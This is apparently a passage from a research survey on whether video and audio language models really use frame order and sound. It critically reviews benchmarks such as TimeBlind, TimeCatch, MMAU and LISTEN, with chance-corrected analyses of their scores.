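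Brief events are much harder to locate. Liu and colleagues asked three open models when the events behind their 300 timed questions occurred, and counted an interval as correct if the overlap was at least 0.5. The average F1 score, which combines missed events and false ones, was 14.6% for Gemma-4-31B, 11.0% for Qwen3.6-27B and 3.7% for InternVL3.5-30B, even though about 97% of the events had at least one frame in the input. The threshold is strict for such short events. If an event lasts 0.54 seconds, an answer of the right length fails when it is more than 0.18 seconds off, which is less than two frames at 8 FPS. Qwen3.6-27B located every necessary event for only 27 questions and answered 44% of those correctly, compared with 30% of the rest.

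## Tests that separate order in time from what single frames show

A model can answer some questions about change over time from a single frame. For example, a video shows a woman taking a cake out of an oven, and the question asks whether she is putting it in or taking it out. If the cake is brown in one frame, the model can tell that she is taking it out. The brown color is a static shortcut, a cue in a single frame that reveals the answer to a question about time. If a video test has enough of these cues, a model can do well without temporal integration, which means combining evidence from several moments.

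### How many questions need the video

Shyamal Buch and colleagues (2022) and Jie Lei and two colleagues (2023) found that models could often answer questions about a whole video from a small subset of its frames. Daniel Cores and colleagues later reported that changing the order of events left scores on several popular tests largely the same. They built TVBench, a multiple-choice test with questions and options designed to be hard to answer without following the video.

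Later audits covered more tests. In one, Video-Oasis, Shim, Park and colleagues (2026) found that models could solve 54% of the samples in existing tests (55% in a revised version) without visual input or without temporal context. On the remaining samples, models barely did better than random guessing, though some of that difficulty may come from how the samples were selected, as with B-Clean. The 54% includes both questions that don't need the video and questions that need the video but not the order of its frames.

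*TempCore* (2025) sorts questions by whether a model can answer them with no frames, and whether the answer depends on which frames it receives. On Video-MME, a test of 2,700 questions, 31% needed no frames, 43% needed frames but not particular ones, and 26% depended on the choice of frames. Across the audited tests, the share that depended on the choice of frames ranged from 5.5% to 31%. Even these questions may not require knowing the order of the frames. If a cup appears for only two seconds, a model needs a frame from those two seconds to tell its colour, but one such frame is enough.

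Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Index*, ran the largest audit, of 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks. They took up to 300 questions from each and recorded how well Gemini 3.5 Flash did with 32 frames per video. Then they gave several models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5, only part of the material, beginning with the answer options alone. In their terms, a benchmark *breaks* at the first level where any of these attempts comes within 5 points of the score with 32 frames. (The count for shuffled or shortened videos in the table is what remains after the published counts.)

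| What the models received | Benchmarks that broke at this level |
|---|---|
| Answer options only | 17 |
| Question and options | 13 |
| Other questions from the same benchmark | 5 |
| One frame, or captions of the frames | 27 |
| Shuffled frames, or a tenth of the video | 15 |
| Did not break | 38 |

Not all 27 benchmarks in the fourth row have static shortcuts. Of the 78 with full results at that level, one frame came close to the 32-frame score on only 8, while captions did so on 23. The captions described all 32 frames, so a model that read them in sequence could still tell what happened first. Claude Opus 5 read the captions, and it may also be better at answering the questions than Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose score was the basis for comparison. The single-frame test is cleaner, and it suggests that few benchmarks that hold up in a blind run can be solved from one frame.

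A benchmark can also break because it is too hard. If Gemini scores close to chance with the full set of frames, guessing will come within 5 points of that score. Song and colleagues note that benchmarks often broke on the options alone when the 32-frame score was near chance. This may explain some of the odd results for the 18 benchmarks that mostly test time, of which 6 broke on the options alone and 10 didn't break at all.

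The researchers had full results at the shuffling level for 51 benchmarks. Models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy when the frames were shuffled, but only 78% when they were given one continuous tenth of the video. Losing most of the content hurt much more than losing the order. That is reasonable for benchmarks about objects or general knowledge, but a problem for those presented as tests of temporal reasoning. On 6 of 15 such benchmarks, models kept over 90% of their accuracy under shuffling. But 7 of the 15 had passed all the earlier levels, which screen for other shortcuts, and on 6 of those 7, shuffling cut accuracy by at least a quarter. Screening out other shortcuts first therefore helps to find tests that need order.

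Newer benchmarks were more often solvable from the text alone, without any video. This was true of 19% of those released up to 2024 and 34% of those released since. The team suspects that language models, which now write or polish many test questions, leave clues to the answers in the wording.

The team also built a new test from the 840 hardest questions left after its screening. Claude Opus 5 beat every open model on this test by more than 37 points with the same input. The screening had removed questions that two open Qwen3-VL models could answer, which probably put those and related models at a disadvantage.

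### When shuffling changes nothing

If a model's score stays the same after researchers shuffle a video's frames, the test may not require their order, or the model may ignore it. To tell which, researchers have to compare several tests or several models.

*What Happens When* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared benchmarks by shuffling the frames given to LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, in versions with 7 and 72 billion parameters. Both versions kept at least 82% of their accuracy on all eight benchmarks. They kept 96% or more on five, including MVBench and EgoSchema, but only 83–86% on TVBench and TempCompass, which focus on time. Since the models are the same throughout, the difference must come from the tests. LLaVA-OneVision uses frame order to some extent, but most of these benchmarks barely require it. TemporalBench is also presented as a test of time, yet the models kept 96–97%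 of their accuracy on it.

Correct guesses make these percentage losses look smaller than they are, just as they distort the mirage score. On TVBench, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 45.3% with the frames in order, so it would have scored about 38% with them shuffled. If guessing scores 33%, shuffling would remove more than half of the model's margin over chance.

*Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* compared specialised classifiers with multimodal models on the same videos. Two classifiers trained to recognise emotions in moving faces lost 15–16% of their F1 score when the frames were shuffled. One of them, MAE-DFER, fell from 0.360 to 0.304 on a set with 11 emotions. Six of the eight multimodal models given the same test changed by less than 5% on both sets of videos. The paper argues that the classifiers' results show the order is useful, so the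 multimodal models must not be using it.

This comparison is more informative than testing only one kind of model on shuffled clips, but it isn't conclusive. The specialised models had trained on clips in their natural order, so shuffled clips were unfamiliar and could have confused them even if order carries little information about emotion. Retraining them on shuffled clips would test this, because if they recovered their original scores, order wasn't necessary for those scores.

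The study's results also give reason to doubt that order matters here. Gemini 2.5 Flash with shuffled frames scored slightly higher than MAE-DFER with ordered frames on both sets of videos, so a model can reach that level without the correct order. The multimodal models may also have had little information about order, because they received one frame per second, while the brief expressions described in the study as most revealing last a quarter to half a second.

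### Videos that contradict common sense

A more direct test of whether a model ignores order is to show events in an unexpected order. A model that uses the order in the video will then answer differently from one that assumes the usual order.

Ahn and colleagues tested whether models follow the order of events in a video, using 830 videos of procedures and instructions, each divided into three to six events. In one video, someone arranges stones and pine needles, lights the needles and is left with ashes. GPT-4o put these events in the right order. When the researchers moved the ashes to the start and the stones to the end, GPT-4o gave the same answer.

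On the larger of the two sets, GPT-4o ordered 40.8% of the original videos correctly but only 2.1% of the rearranged ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 32.6% to 2.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 37.6% to 1.8%. The team then examined the videos that each model had ordered correctly before the rearrangement but incorrectly after it. Across both sets and all three models, 78–93% of these wrong answers repeated the model's first answer. If the models had just been confused, their wrong answers would have varied more. They were evidently relying on how such events usually go, much as a model relies on the usual colour of bananas.

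The same study includes VECTOR, a test whose videos join unrelated clips, such as someone swimming and someone eating spaghetti, so models have no familiar story to rely on. The model lists the events in order, choosing from 20 labels. The table shows how many events each model named, regardless of order, and how often it got the whole sequence right.

| | Four events: named | Four events: sequence right | Eight events: named | Eight events: sequence right |
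|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.0% | 85.0% | 96.9% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.5% | 80.0% | 92.4% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.3% | 78.0% | 87.8% | 59.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 81.1% | 23.0% | 79.6% | 0.3% |

Ahn and colleagues interpret the drop in accuracy from four events to eight as difficulty with temporal order. That fits LLaVA-OneVision, which named most of the events but almost never got all eight in sequence. GPT-4o's results don't fit, because missed events alone could explain its failures. If it missed each event independently 7.6% of the time, it would name all eight in $0.924^8 \approx 53\%$ of videos, almost exactly how often it got the sequence right.

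Another measure in the study supports this without assuming independence. It finds the longest series of events that appears in the same order in the model's answer and in the video. In the longer videos, GPT-4o named 92.4% of the events, and this series covered 91.9% of them. The model therefore put nearly every event it named in the right order, and its main problem was leaving events out.

So the same model could report the order of unrelated events but usually gave the expected order when the events belonged to a familiar procedure. But the two sets of videos also differ in difficulty. GPT-4o had trouble with the instructional videos even before the rearrangement, and a model may rely more on its expectations when it can't easily tell the events apart. All three commercial models are from 2024.

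### TimeBlind: two videos and two questions

*TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a test designed so that neither the text nor a typical frame gives away the answer. Each of its 600 instances has two videos with the same people, objects and background that differ only in how something happens over time. For example, a person shakes a cup in one video and holds it still in the other. Each instance also has two questions, such as "Is the person shaking the cup?" and "Is the person holding the cup still?" The answer to each question changes between the videos, and the two questions have different answers within each video.

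GPT-5 wrote most of the plans for the videos and questions. People then recorded 58% of the videos, found 24% on the internet and made 18% in simulators such as Unity. The average video lasts 8.5 seconds. Two reviewers checked each instance and kept it only if both approved all four combinations of video and question.

The model sees one video and one question at a time, so each instance gives four separate trials, which Li and colleagues score in four ways. The table shows what two models that ignore the video would score, one that answers from the question alone and one that flips a coin for each answer.

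| Measure | What earns credit | Ignores the video | Flips a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Each correct answer | 50% | 50% |
| Video accuracy | Both questions right for one video | 0–50% | 25% |
| Question accuracy | One question right for both videos | 0% | 25% |
| Instance accuracy | All four answers right | 0% | 6.25% |

A model that ignores the video gives the same answer to "Is the person shaking the cup?" for both videos. The correct answers differ, so it is right exactly once. The same is true for the other question, so it gets two of the four answers right, or 50%. But it never gets a question right for both videos, so its question accuracy and instance accuracy are zero. Guessing yes or no at random gets all four right with probability $(1/2)^4$, or 6.25%.

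Video accuracy is less strict. A model that always answers "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second gets both right for the shaking video and both wrong for the other video. Its video accuracy is then 50%, although it has only detected that the two questions are opposites.

The main results are for one frame per second.

| | Accuracy | Video accuracy | Question accuracy | Instance accuracy |
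|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.3% | 98.9% | 98.8% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2% | 66.0% | 60.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5 | 77.3% | 67.2% | 58.5% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 43.5% |
| Molmo2-8B | 68.7% | 52.4% | 41.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.9% | 51.7% | 38.1% | 25.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.2% | 38.5% | 30.6% | 13.6% |

The fall from 76.2% to 48.2% for Gemini 3 Pro looks dramatic, but most of it is arithmetic. Suppose a model sees the difference in a share $k$ of the instances and ignores the video in the rest. Its instance accuracy is $k$, and its ordinary accuracy is

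$$k + \frac{1-k}{2} = \frac{1+k}{2}.$$

An ordinary accuracy of 76.2% would then mean that $k$ is 52%, not far from the measured 48.2%. The two scores describe roughly the same ability, but anyone who sees only the first can easily forget that guessing alone would score 50%.

Every model also scores lower on question accuracy than on video accuracy. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that models rely on textual patterns more than they misread the picture. That would follow if a model often recognises that the questions are opposites but can't tell which one fits the video, since such a model can score up to 50% on video accuracy and zero on question accuracy.

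The human score comes from four people, who each answered one of the four trials in every instance, so nobody could compare the two videos. The standard was demanding, since an instance counted as correct only if all four answers were right.

### Checking TimeBlind for shortcuts

Li and colleagues ran GPT-5 again with less information to check that TimeBlind has no easy way around the videos.

| What GPT-5 received | Accuracy | Instance accuracy |
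|---|---|---|
| Frames in order | 77.3% | 46.3% |
| One random frame | 52.2% | 4.5% |
| Shuffled frames | 49.6% | 3.0% |
| No frames | 47.3% | 1.5% |

All three controls brought accuracy close to 50%. Shuffling is the most useful of them because it keeps every frame but still removes all of GPT-5's advantage over chance. This shows that the test requires frame order and that GPT-5 uses it. If GPT-5's score on another test doesn't drop when the frames are shuffled, the more likely explanation is that that test doesn't require frame order.

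Small visual differences between the two videos of a pair don't seem to help much either. GPT-5 got 45.6% of instances right among the 30% of pairs that were most similar by an image encoder's measure, and 47.8% among the 30% that were least similar. Using GPT-5 to write the plans doesn't seem to have favoured it. On 50 extra instances that people planned, GPT-5 scored 48% and Gemini 3 Pro 52%, close to their main results.

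Both leading models did worst on the category covering how an event unfolds, such as its speed, force, direction or number of repetitions. GPT-5 got 32.4% of these instances right and Gemini 3 Pro 37.3%. Li and colleagues conclude that models have trouble with the physics of movement. But scores varied within the category. Gemini scored 57.1% on speed and 50.0% on force but only 24.3% on direction, while GPT-5 scored 21.4% on speed and 40.0% on direction. The percentages imply only 28 instances for speed and 18 for force, so each model's apparent strengths could change with a larger sample. Direction has 70 instances, which makes Gemini's weakness there somewhat more credible.

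### More frames and more reasoning

The people watched the videos, while the models received about eight or nine frames of each. Some of the 50-point gap between people and Gemini 3 Pro could therefore come from missing frames. The next table gives instance accuracy at higher frame rates.

| | 1 frame per second | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48.2% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5 | 46.3% | 51.0% | 49.3% |
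| Molmo2-8B | 31.2% | 31.7% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 25.8% | 35.0% | 26.5% |

Five frames per second raised the scores of three of the four models by 5 to 9 points. At ten frames per second, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-235B lost most of that gain and GPT-5 lost about a third of it. In the emotion study, Qwen2.5-VL and an emotion-recognition model also improved up to about five frames per second and then got worse. More frames give a model more evidence about a movement, but they also make the input longer and more repetitive, which these models apparently handle badly. Even at the best rate, Gemini 3 Pro remained 42 points behind people.

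Reasoning before answering also helped. Li and colleagues tested this on a random 30% of the instances, at one frame per second. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-235B scored 36.1%, compared with 25.6% for the standard version. For the model with 8 billion parameters, the scores were 27.8% and 19.4%. GPT-5 gained 3.3 points, a net six of 180 instances, which could be luck. Size had a weaker effect than reasoning, since going from 8 billion to 235 billion parameters added only 6.1 points to the standard Qwen3-VL. No run in the comparison combined the best frame rate with extra reasoning, so the highest score these models could reach is unknown. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do considerably better.

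### Other paired tests

TimeBlind is one of several tests that apply the idea of Winoground to video. TempCompass (2024) makes its pairs by playing a clip backwards or changing its speed. A clip and its reversal contain exactly the same frames, unlike two separate recordings. But reversal can produce events that never happen, such as a spilled drink flowing back into a cup, so a model may do badly because the video is strange.

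In Vinoground (2024), a model answers the same question about two videos that differ in how events unfold over time. Li and colleagues report that the best model scored 40 points below people. In 2025, Benno Krojer and colleagues used minimal video pairs to test models' understanding of physical events. AoTBench, by Zihui Xue and two colleagues, tests whether models are sensitive to the direction of time. Xue and colleagues also found that models score nearly the same on several older tests when the events are out of order.

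TimeBlind mainly adds the second question, which lowers the chance of getting a pair of videos right by guessing from 25% to 6.25% and makes a moderate score easier to interpret. None of these pairings rules out every shortcut, so each test still needs its own runs with single and shuffled frames.

### TimeCatch: spotting two swapped frames

Paired tests still require a model to understand a question about the events. TimeCatch, a test introduced in *What's the Catch?* (Hradil and Sánchez Villegas, 2026), uses almost no language. It shows the model a sequence of four to eight frames, usually a second or more apart. In half of the sequences, two neighbouring frames are swapped. The model has to say whether there is a swap or, in a separate task, where it is. As a control, the researchers replaced one frame with random noise and asked the same two questions about it.

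They used four kinds of footage and tested five open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. Qwen3-VL-8B did best overall.

| Footage | Swap detected | Swap located | Noise detected | Noise located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colliding 3D objects | 51.9% | 25.6% | 93.3% | 98.9% |
| Moving 2D shapes | 53.3% | 24.5% | 98.1% | 96.3% |
| Driving | 51.9% | 24.7% | 99.6% | 92.7% |
| Olympic diving | 57.4% | 43.2% | 94.1% | 99.4% |

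Guessing earns 50% on detection, so Qwen3-VL-8B could hardly detect the swaps. The noise results show that it processed the frames and could refer to them by number. But a frame of pure noise is much easier to spot than two frames in the wrong order, as Hradil and Sánchez Villegas acknowledge, so the gap is partly due to the easier control. A frame from another video of the same kind would be a fairer control.

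For locating the swap, the published guessing rates are 4–13%, which seem to assume that the model picks any two frames. But the prompt tells the model that the two frames are neighbours. With $n$ frames there are only $n - 1$ neighbouring pairs, so a sensible guesser succeeds with probability

$$\frac{1}{n-1}.$$

Based on the average sequence lengths, that is about 15% for the 3D objects, 17% for the 2D shapes, 20% for driving and 29% for diving. The other four models scored close to these rates in most cases. Qwen3-VL-8B scored above them on all four kinds of footage, so it did pick up some evidence about order but rarely used it to report a swap.

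When the model got the location wrong, it tended to choose position 2 wherever the swap really was. If it had found roughly the right part of the sequence, its wrong answers would have clustered around the true position. Always choosing the same position scores no better than guessing, because the swaps are spread evenly over the positions.

People did much better, detecting swaps 75–92% of the time and locating them 83–89% of the time on 72 sequences from each kind of footage. Hradil and Sánchez Villegas's description of these results as near-ceiling is generous for detection, since 75% on a yes-or-no task is only halfway between guessing and a perfect score. Participants could also flip between frames with the arrow keys, which makes a backwards movement easier to see.

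The standard prompt included a short description of the scene, such as the type of dive. Removing it raised Qwen3-VL-8B's detection of swaps by 17.2 points on diving, to nearly 75%, and by 7 points on the 3D objects, but lowered it by 1 point on driving. The other models mostly changed less. The near-chance scores in the table are therefore not a limit on what a model can do, because a model that seems unable to detect order under one prompt may detect a good deal of it under another. Rewording the instructions had little effect, and switching on reasoning improved detection on some footage and worsened it on other footage.

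Larger Qwen3-VL models were also better at detecting swaps. Across sizes from 2 to 32 billion parameters, detection improved mainly between 4 and 32 billion, while locating the swaps improved less consistently. TimeCatch tested no commercial models and none with more than 32 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about the strongest current systems.

A small training experiment suggests that the weakness isn't inherent in these models' design. After training on swapped sequences of the 3D objects, the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL improved from 49.6% to 96.5% on new sequences of the same kind. It also improved from 44.1% to 68.1% on diving, which it had never trained on, but only from 50.0% to 52.7% on driving. The model may have learned how colliding objects and falling bodies move, which would help little with sequences filmed from a moving car.

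## Ignored sound, and sound matched to the wrong source

The video tests so far cover pictures, but most videos have a soundtrack, and some models accept audio alone. A model that accepts sound can still ignore it and answer from the text of the question. It can also follow a speaker's words but miss the tone of voice, or identify a sound but match it to the wrong object or moment.

### Answering without the recording

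One task in MMAU, a test of speech, music and other sounds, is to "identify the source of the moo sound" in a recording. The word "moo" already points to a cow. In *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026) used eight audio models with 3 to 30 billion parameters to measure how well questions in MMAU and two similar tests, MMAR and MMAU-Pro, can be answered from text alone. Developers usually build such models by training a text-only language model further on recordings. The researchers gave the questions to the original text model, to the audio model without the recording, and to the audio model with it. The table shows average accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

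| Test | Original text model | Audio model, no recording | Audio model with recording | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 37.4% | 44.6% | 68.6% | 25.0% |
| MMAR | 30.4% | 34.2% | 56.5% | 25.0% |
| MMAU-Pro | 29.5% | 36.0% | 50.0% | 25.9% |

Foo and colleagues report that the models keep 60–72% of their accuracy without the recording. Like the mirage score, this ratio includes lucky guesses. After correcting the averages for chance, the ratio is 45% for MMAU, 29% for MMAR and 42% for MMAU-Pro.

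Without sound, the audio models also did better than the text models they came from. The researchers take this as a sign that audio training makes a model rely more on text. On MMAU, however, three of the eight models account for most of the difference. One is Voxtral-Mini, whose text model scored 23.0%, slightly below chance, perhaps because it often gave no usable answer. Another is Audio Flamingo 3, which scored 60.9% without sound. Qwen2.5-Omni, which came from the same text model, scored 48.7% without sound, and the text model itself scored 45.5%. On MMAR, Audio Flamingo 3 did slightly worse than the text model, so its gain on MMAU may simply come from training on questions more like MMAU's than MMAR's.

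Foo and colleagues left out the recording, whereas some earlier experiments replaced it with 30 seconds of silence. The audio encoder still turns a silent recording into tokens, and research they cite found that silence can change a model's answers whatever the task. Silence is also evidence, because if a question asks which animal is calling and the recording is silent, the best answer is that none is. Without a recording, the model can answer only from the text and what it already knows. But the question still mentions a recording, so this run can produce mirages. It also doesn't show how a model handles a real recording in which nothing is audible.

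The researchers then cut each recording into two to five equal pieces and asked the question about each piece. On average, 22–30% of the questions needed sound, meaning that a model got them right with the recording and wrong without it. Of these, only 3.0–4.2% needed the whole recording, meaning that the model got them wrong on every piece. As with B-Clean, one lucky answer excludes a question, so this rule undercounts the questions that need the whole recording. With four options and five pieces, random guessing produces at least one right answer 76% of the time.

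Average accuracy over the two halves of a recording is more informative, since lucky guesses don't accumulate.

| Questions | Whole recording | One half (average) | No recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, MMAU | 67.2% | 57.5% | 39.5% |
| Speech, MMAR | 61.9% | 52.7% | 34.9% |
| Sounds, MMAU | 72.8% | 68.3% | 47.2% |
| Music, MMAU | 65.9% | 64.6% | 47.1% |
| Sounds, MMAU-Pro | 44.5% | 43.7% | 41.6% |

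If the evidence for each question lay in only one half of the recording, the score in the middle column would be midway between the other two. For speech, it is only about 4 points above the midpoint, so one half often lacks the answer. For music, either half is nearly as good as the whole, which is reasonable if a question asks about the instrument or the style. The last row is more worrying, because the recording adds less than 3 points on questions that are supposed to be about sound.

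In *AuditoryBench++* (2025), both language models and audio models scored close to chance when they had to compare sounds from text alone. Comparisons may therefore be a good format for questions that are meant to require listening to the recording.

### Words against tone of voice

A speaker can say "It's eleven o'clock" in a bored, frightened or furious voice, and the transcript will be the same. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called LISTEN, designed to separate the emotion in the words from the emotion in the voice. It has 7,939 multiple-choice questions in four conditions: neutral words in an emotional voice; words and voice that agree; words and voice that conflict, as in sarcasm; and sounds without words, such as laughter and sighs.

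In the first three conditions, a model received the transcript, the recording or both. With the transcript alone, the correct answer is "neutral" for neutral sentences and the emotion the words express for sarcastic ones. With the recording, the correct answer is the speaker's emotion. The table shows two of the five audio models. Its last column gives the score from always choosing the most common emotion when the recording is supplied.

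| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro: transcript | Recording | Both | Qwen2.5-Omni: transcript | Recording | Both | Most common emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words | 96.6% | 34.9% | 41.7% | 85.4% | 34.0% | 19.8% | 16.9% |
| Agreement | 38.8% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 36.4% | 36.6% | 38.6% | 26.5% |
| Conflict | 31.8% | 36.9% | 42.6% | 34.0% | 38.5% | 39.1% | 39.0% |
| No words | – | 15.7% | – | – | 22.7% | – | 32.6% |

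The 96.6% for neutral transcripts only shows how often the model answered "neutral", so it is weak evidence of ability. The second row is better evidence that models make little use of the voice. In that row, the recording contains the same words as the transcript, spoken in a voice that expresses the same emotion, yet it hardly helps either model. The largest gain among the five audio models was 5 points, for Baichuan-Omni-1.5.

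Qwen2.5-Omni's score on neutrally worded sentences fell from 34.0% to 19.8% when it was given the transcript along with the recording, although the recording already contains the same words. The neutral words may have made it answer "neutral" more often. But the question also changed, from focusing on the voice to covering voice and words together, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose by almost 7 points under the same change.

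Chen and colleagues conclude that models largely transcribe speech and rely on the words, but the results without words complicate this. Laughter and sighs contain no words to distract a model, yet all five audio models scored only between 15.7% and 22.7% on them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still answered "neutral" most of the time. Gemini's difficulty is therefore at least partly in recognising emotion from the sound itself.

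The sarcastic clips show some sensitivity to the recording. To allow for the fact that a model favours some answers, the researchers calculate the accuracy it would get by giving its usual mix of answers at random,

$$\sum_i p_i q_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of its answers that name emotion $i$ and $q_i$ is the share of clips for which that emotion is correct. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on sarcastic recordings this is 22.5%, well below its actual 36.9%. With the recording, its answers also shifted towards ridicule and frustration, so it seems to detect the sarcasm without identifying the particular emotion behind it. (The clips come from television shows, where audience laughter could also give the joke away.)

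The first condition could support a stricter test because its actors spoke the same fixed sentences with different emotions. Recordings of one sentence in two emotions would form a minimal pair, and a model that used only the words would never get both right.

### A quiet dog and a bark off screen

In a video, a model also has to identify where a sound comes from. Suppose a dog lies on a kitchen floor with its mouth shut while another dog barks outside. A model that describes "a dog barking in a kitchen" may have detected the bark and the visible dog correctly but wrongly matched them. Or it may have inferred the barking from the image alone. To distinguish these errors, a tester needs separate questions about the sound, the image and the match between them, and several versions of the clip.

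| Version of the clip | Hearing: "Is there a bark?" | Seeing: "Is a dog visible?" | Matching: "Is the visible dog barking?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible dog barks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quiet dog, bark off screen | Yes | Yes | No |
| Quiet dog, no bark | No | Yes | No |
| Empty kitchen, bark off screen | Yes | No | No |

A model that infers the bark from the sight of a dog gets the hearing question right in the first two versions and wrong in the last two. A model that infers a dog from the bark fails the seeing question in the empty kitchen. A model that hears and sees correctly but pairs any bark with any dog fails only the matching question in the second version. Always answering "no" to the matching question is right in three of the four versions, so a model should get credit for a question only if it answers correctly in all four.

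The frames also have to show whether the dog's mouth opens, but frame sampling can miss a single short bark. The tester can avoid this by showing a dog that barks repeatedly in the first version and one that keeps its mouth shut throughout the second, with the same soundtrack for both.

A question can also assume the wrong source for a sound, as "Why is the dog in the kitchen barking?" does if the barking comes from elsewhere. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) tests models on questions that contain a false visual or audio detail like this. Models can choose one of four ordinary answers, or answer that the visual detail is wrong or that the audio detail is wrong. The main problem for the eight open models in the study was that they failed to detect misleading details.

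### Sounds that models infer from the picture

In *When Vision Speaks for Sound*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) took videos of accidents such as falls, crashes and breakages, muted some and gave others the soundtrack of a different video. Each model described what it heard, or what it saw and heard, and GPT-5.4 sorted the descriptions into categories. The table gives the share of correct responses.

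| Model | Original sound | Muted | Original soundtrack | Another video's soundtrack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 13.4% | 93.6% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 95.1% | 0.0% | 75.4% | 37.3% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 100.0% | 19.0% | 95.8% | 4.9% |
| Ming-Omni 2.0 | 95.7% | 54.9% | 90.1% | 15.5% |

Qwen3-Omni never reported that the muted videos were silent, and most of the models' errors on them were descriptions of sounds that would have suited the picture. The prompt encouraged this, because "Describe the audio you hear in this video" implies that there is something to hear. Asking directly whether a sound is present doesn't necessarily prevent the error. In an example from *When Eyes and Ears Disagree* (2025), a cello is visible but its sound is missing, and every model asked whether there was a cello sound failed to notice that it was missing.

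The prompt for the swapped soundtracks asked models to describe what they saw and heard, but did not mention that the two might not match. A model might describe both accurately without commenting on the conflict, so those scores depend partly on how the judge treated such descriptions. A follow-up question about what caused the sound would show whether the model had missed the conflict or only left it out.

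Wen and colleagues also queried GPT-5.5 through an interface that passed it only the frames. When asked whether one video was in sync, it answered that "the impact sound lines up with the visual fall". This is a mirage in sound, and it suggests that a fluent description of a soundtrack is weak evidence that the model heard it. Wen and colleagues cite *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) as one of two recent studies that also observed models favouring the picture and inventing sounds from it.

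Models also make the reverse error and report seeing objects that they have only heard. Kim Sung-Bin and colleagues published AVHBench, a test of hallucinations across sound and picture, in 2025. *When Eyes and Ears Disagree* credits them with showing that models invent both sounds and visible objects. Earlier tests relied mainly on environmental sounds such as barks and sirens. *SVHalluc* (2026) uses speech instead and tests whether a model can match what someone says to the scene without inventing objects or events. Speech poses a different difficulty because a narrator can mention a dog that never appears.

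Models can also attribute speech to the wrong speaker. *OmniAssistBench* (2026) reports that models tended to mistake background speech in a video for new instructions from the user, and then forgot the original request. The same study shows that comparing only scores can hide the effect of sound on a model's answers. On some tasks, removing the audio hardly changed the total score because the models mostly swapped one wrong answer for another.

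### How sound and pictures share a timeline

A model that receives sound and frames together needs a way to match those from the same moment. Software divides the video into short intervals and assigns sound and picture tokens to them. *SyncRA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement in four open models. With the paper's settings, Qwen3-Omni receives the full soundtrack and two frames per second, and merges each pair of frames, so an interval lasts about one second. MiniCPM-o 4.5 also uses one-second intervals, while Qwen2.5-Omni and Nemotron 3 Nano Omni use two-second ones. Some models alternate sound and picture tokens interval by interval, while others keep them in separate blocks and match them by timestamp. In both cases, the position codes have to carry the timing into the language model.

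The alignment between sound and image can fail before the language model processes either. If a door slams and a dog opens its mouth half a second later, both may fall into the same interval, and the grouping doesn't show which of them made a noise. The intervals are longer in long videos. With the limit of 256 frames that Xu and colleagues used for Qwen3-Omni, a ten-minute video gets one frame every 2.3 seconds, and each merged pair covers 4.7 seconds.

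Even when the intervals are right, the model may not connect a sound with the picture from the same interval. In clips of one to three minutes, a linear decoder could estimate the time of an interval from Qwen3-Omni's internal state with an average error of 9.0 seconds for sound and 5.7 seconds for pictures, compared with about 31 seconds for decoders trained on shuffled times. The internal state therefore contains rough timing information for both. But in a version fine-tuned only on correct answers, when each sound vector was matched to the most similar picture vector, and vice versa, the match came from the same interval only 13% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance.

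The model may still be able to connect the two despite that figure, because its attention layers can link vectors that don't resemble each other. Changing the soundtrack tests the connection more directly.

### Moving the soundtrack

Wen and colleagues shifted the soundtrack earlier or later by about two seconds and asked models whether sound and picture were in sync. Qwen3-Omni was right on 100% of the untouched videos and 1.4% of the shifted ones, because it nearly always answered "in sync". Its intervals of about one second are short enough to register such a shift, so their length probably doesn't explain the failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.9% on untouched videos and 46.5% on shifted ones, where it also had to name the direction of the shift. Both models average 50.7% across the two scores, barely more than the 50% from always answering "in sync". But in a second set of videos, Gemini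 did better on larger shifts, which suggests that it detects some of them, while Qwen3-Omni failed at every size. On a similar task in *AVTrace* (2026), only two models, both with extra training, beat the 55.6% from always giving the more common answer.

A model can also answer "out of sync" without knowing which sounds go with which actions. *Modality-Shift Contrastive Decoding for Temporally Grounded Audio-Visual Understanding* (2026) therefore tests whether models can identify the action visible when a cue sound plays. Each clip shows four actions. Moving the soundtrack by 4, 8 or 16 seconds can place the cue over a different action, which changes the correct answer. In those cases, the open model OmniVinci did not consistently change its answer to match.

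However, a model can have a reason to keep the old answer, because the whole soundtrack moved, including any noise that the actions made. If the cue first played over chopping sounds, it still did after the shift, so a model could choose "chopping" from the sound alone. That would be an audio shortcut, since the model would have listened to the soundtrack without matching it to the picture.

Xu and colleagues use spoken phrases and swap parts of the video as well as the sound. In one clip, someone says "until Christmas" while a bearded man is on screen outside a log wall. The model has to choose which of four scenes from the clip is on screen during the phrase. Swapping either the sound or the pictures between two moments puts a bedroom on screen during the phrase, which changes the correct answer. Swapping both moves the phrase and the bearded man together to a different time.

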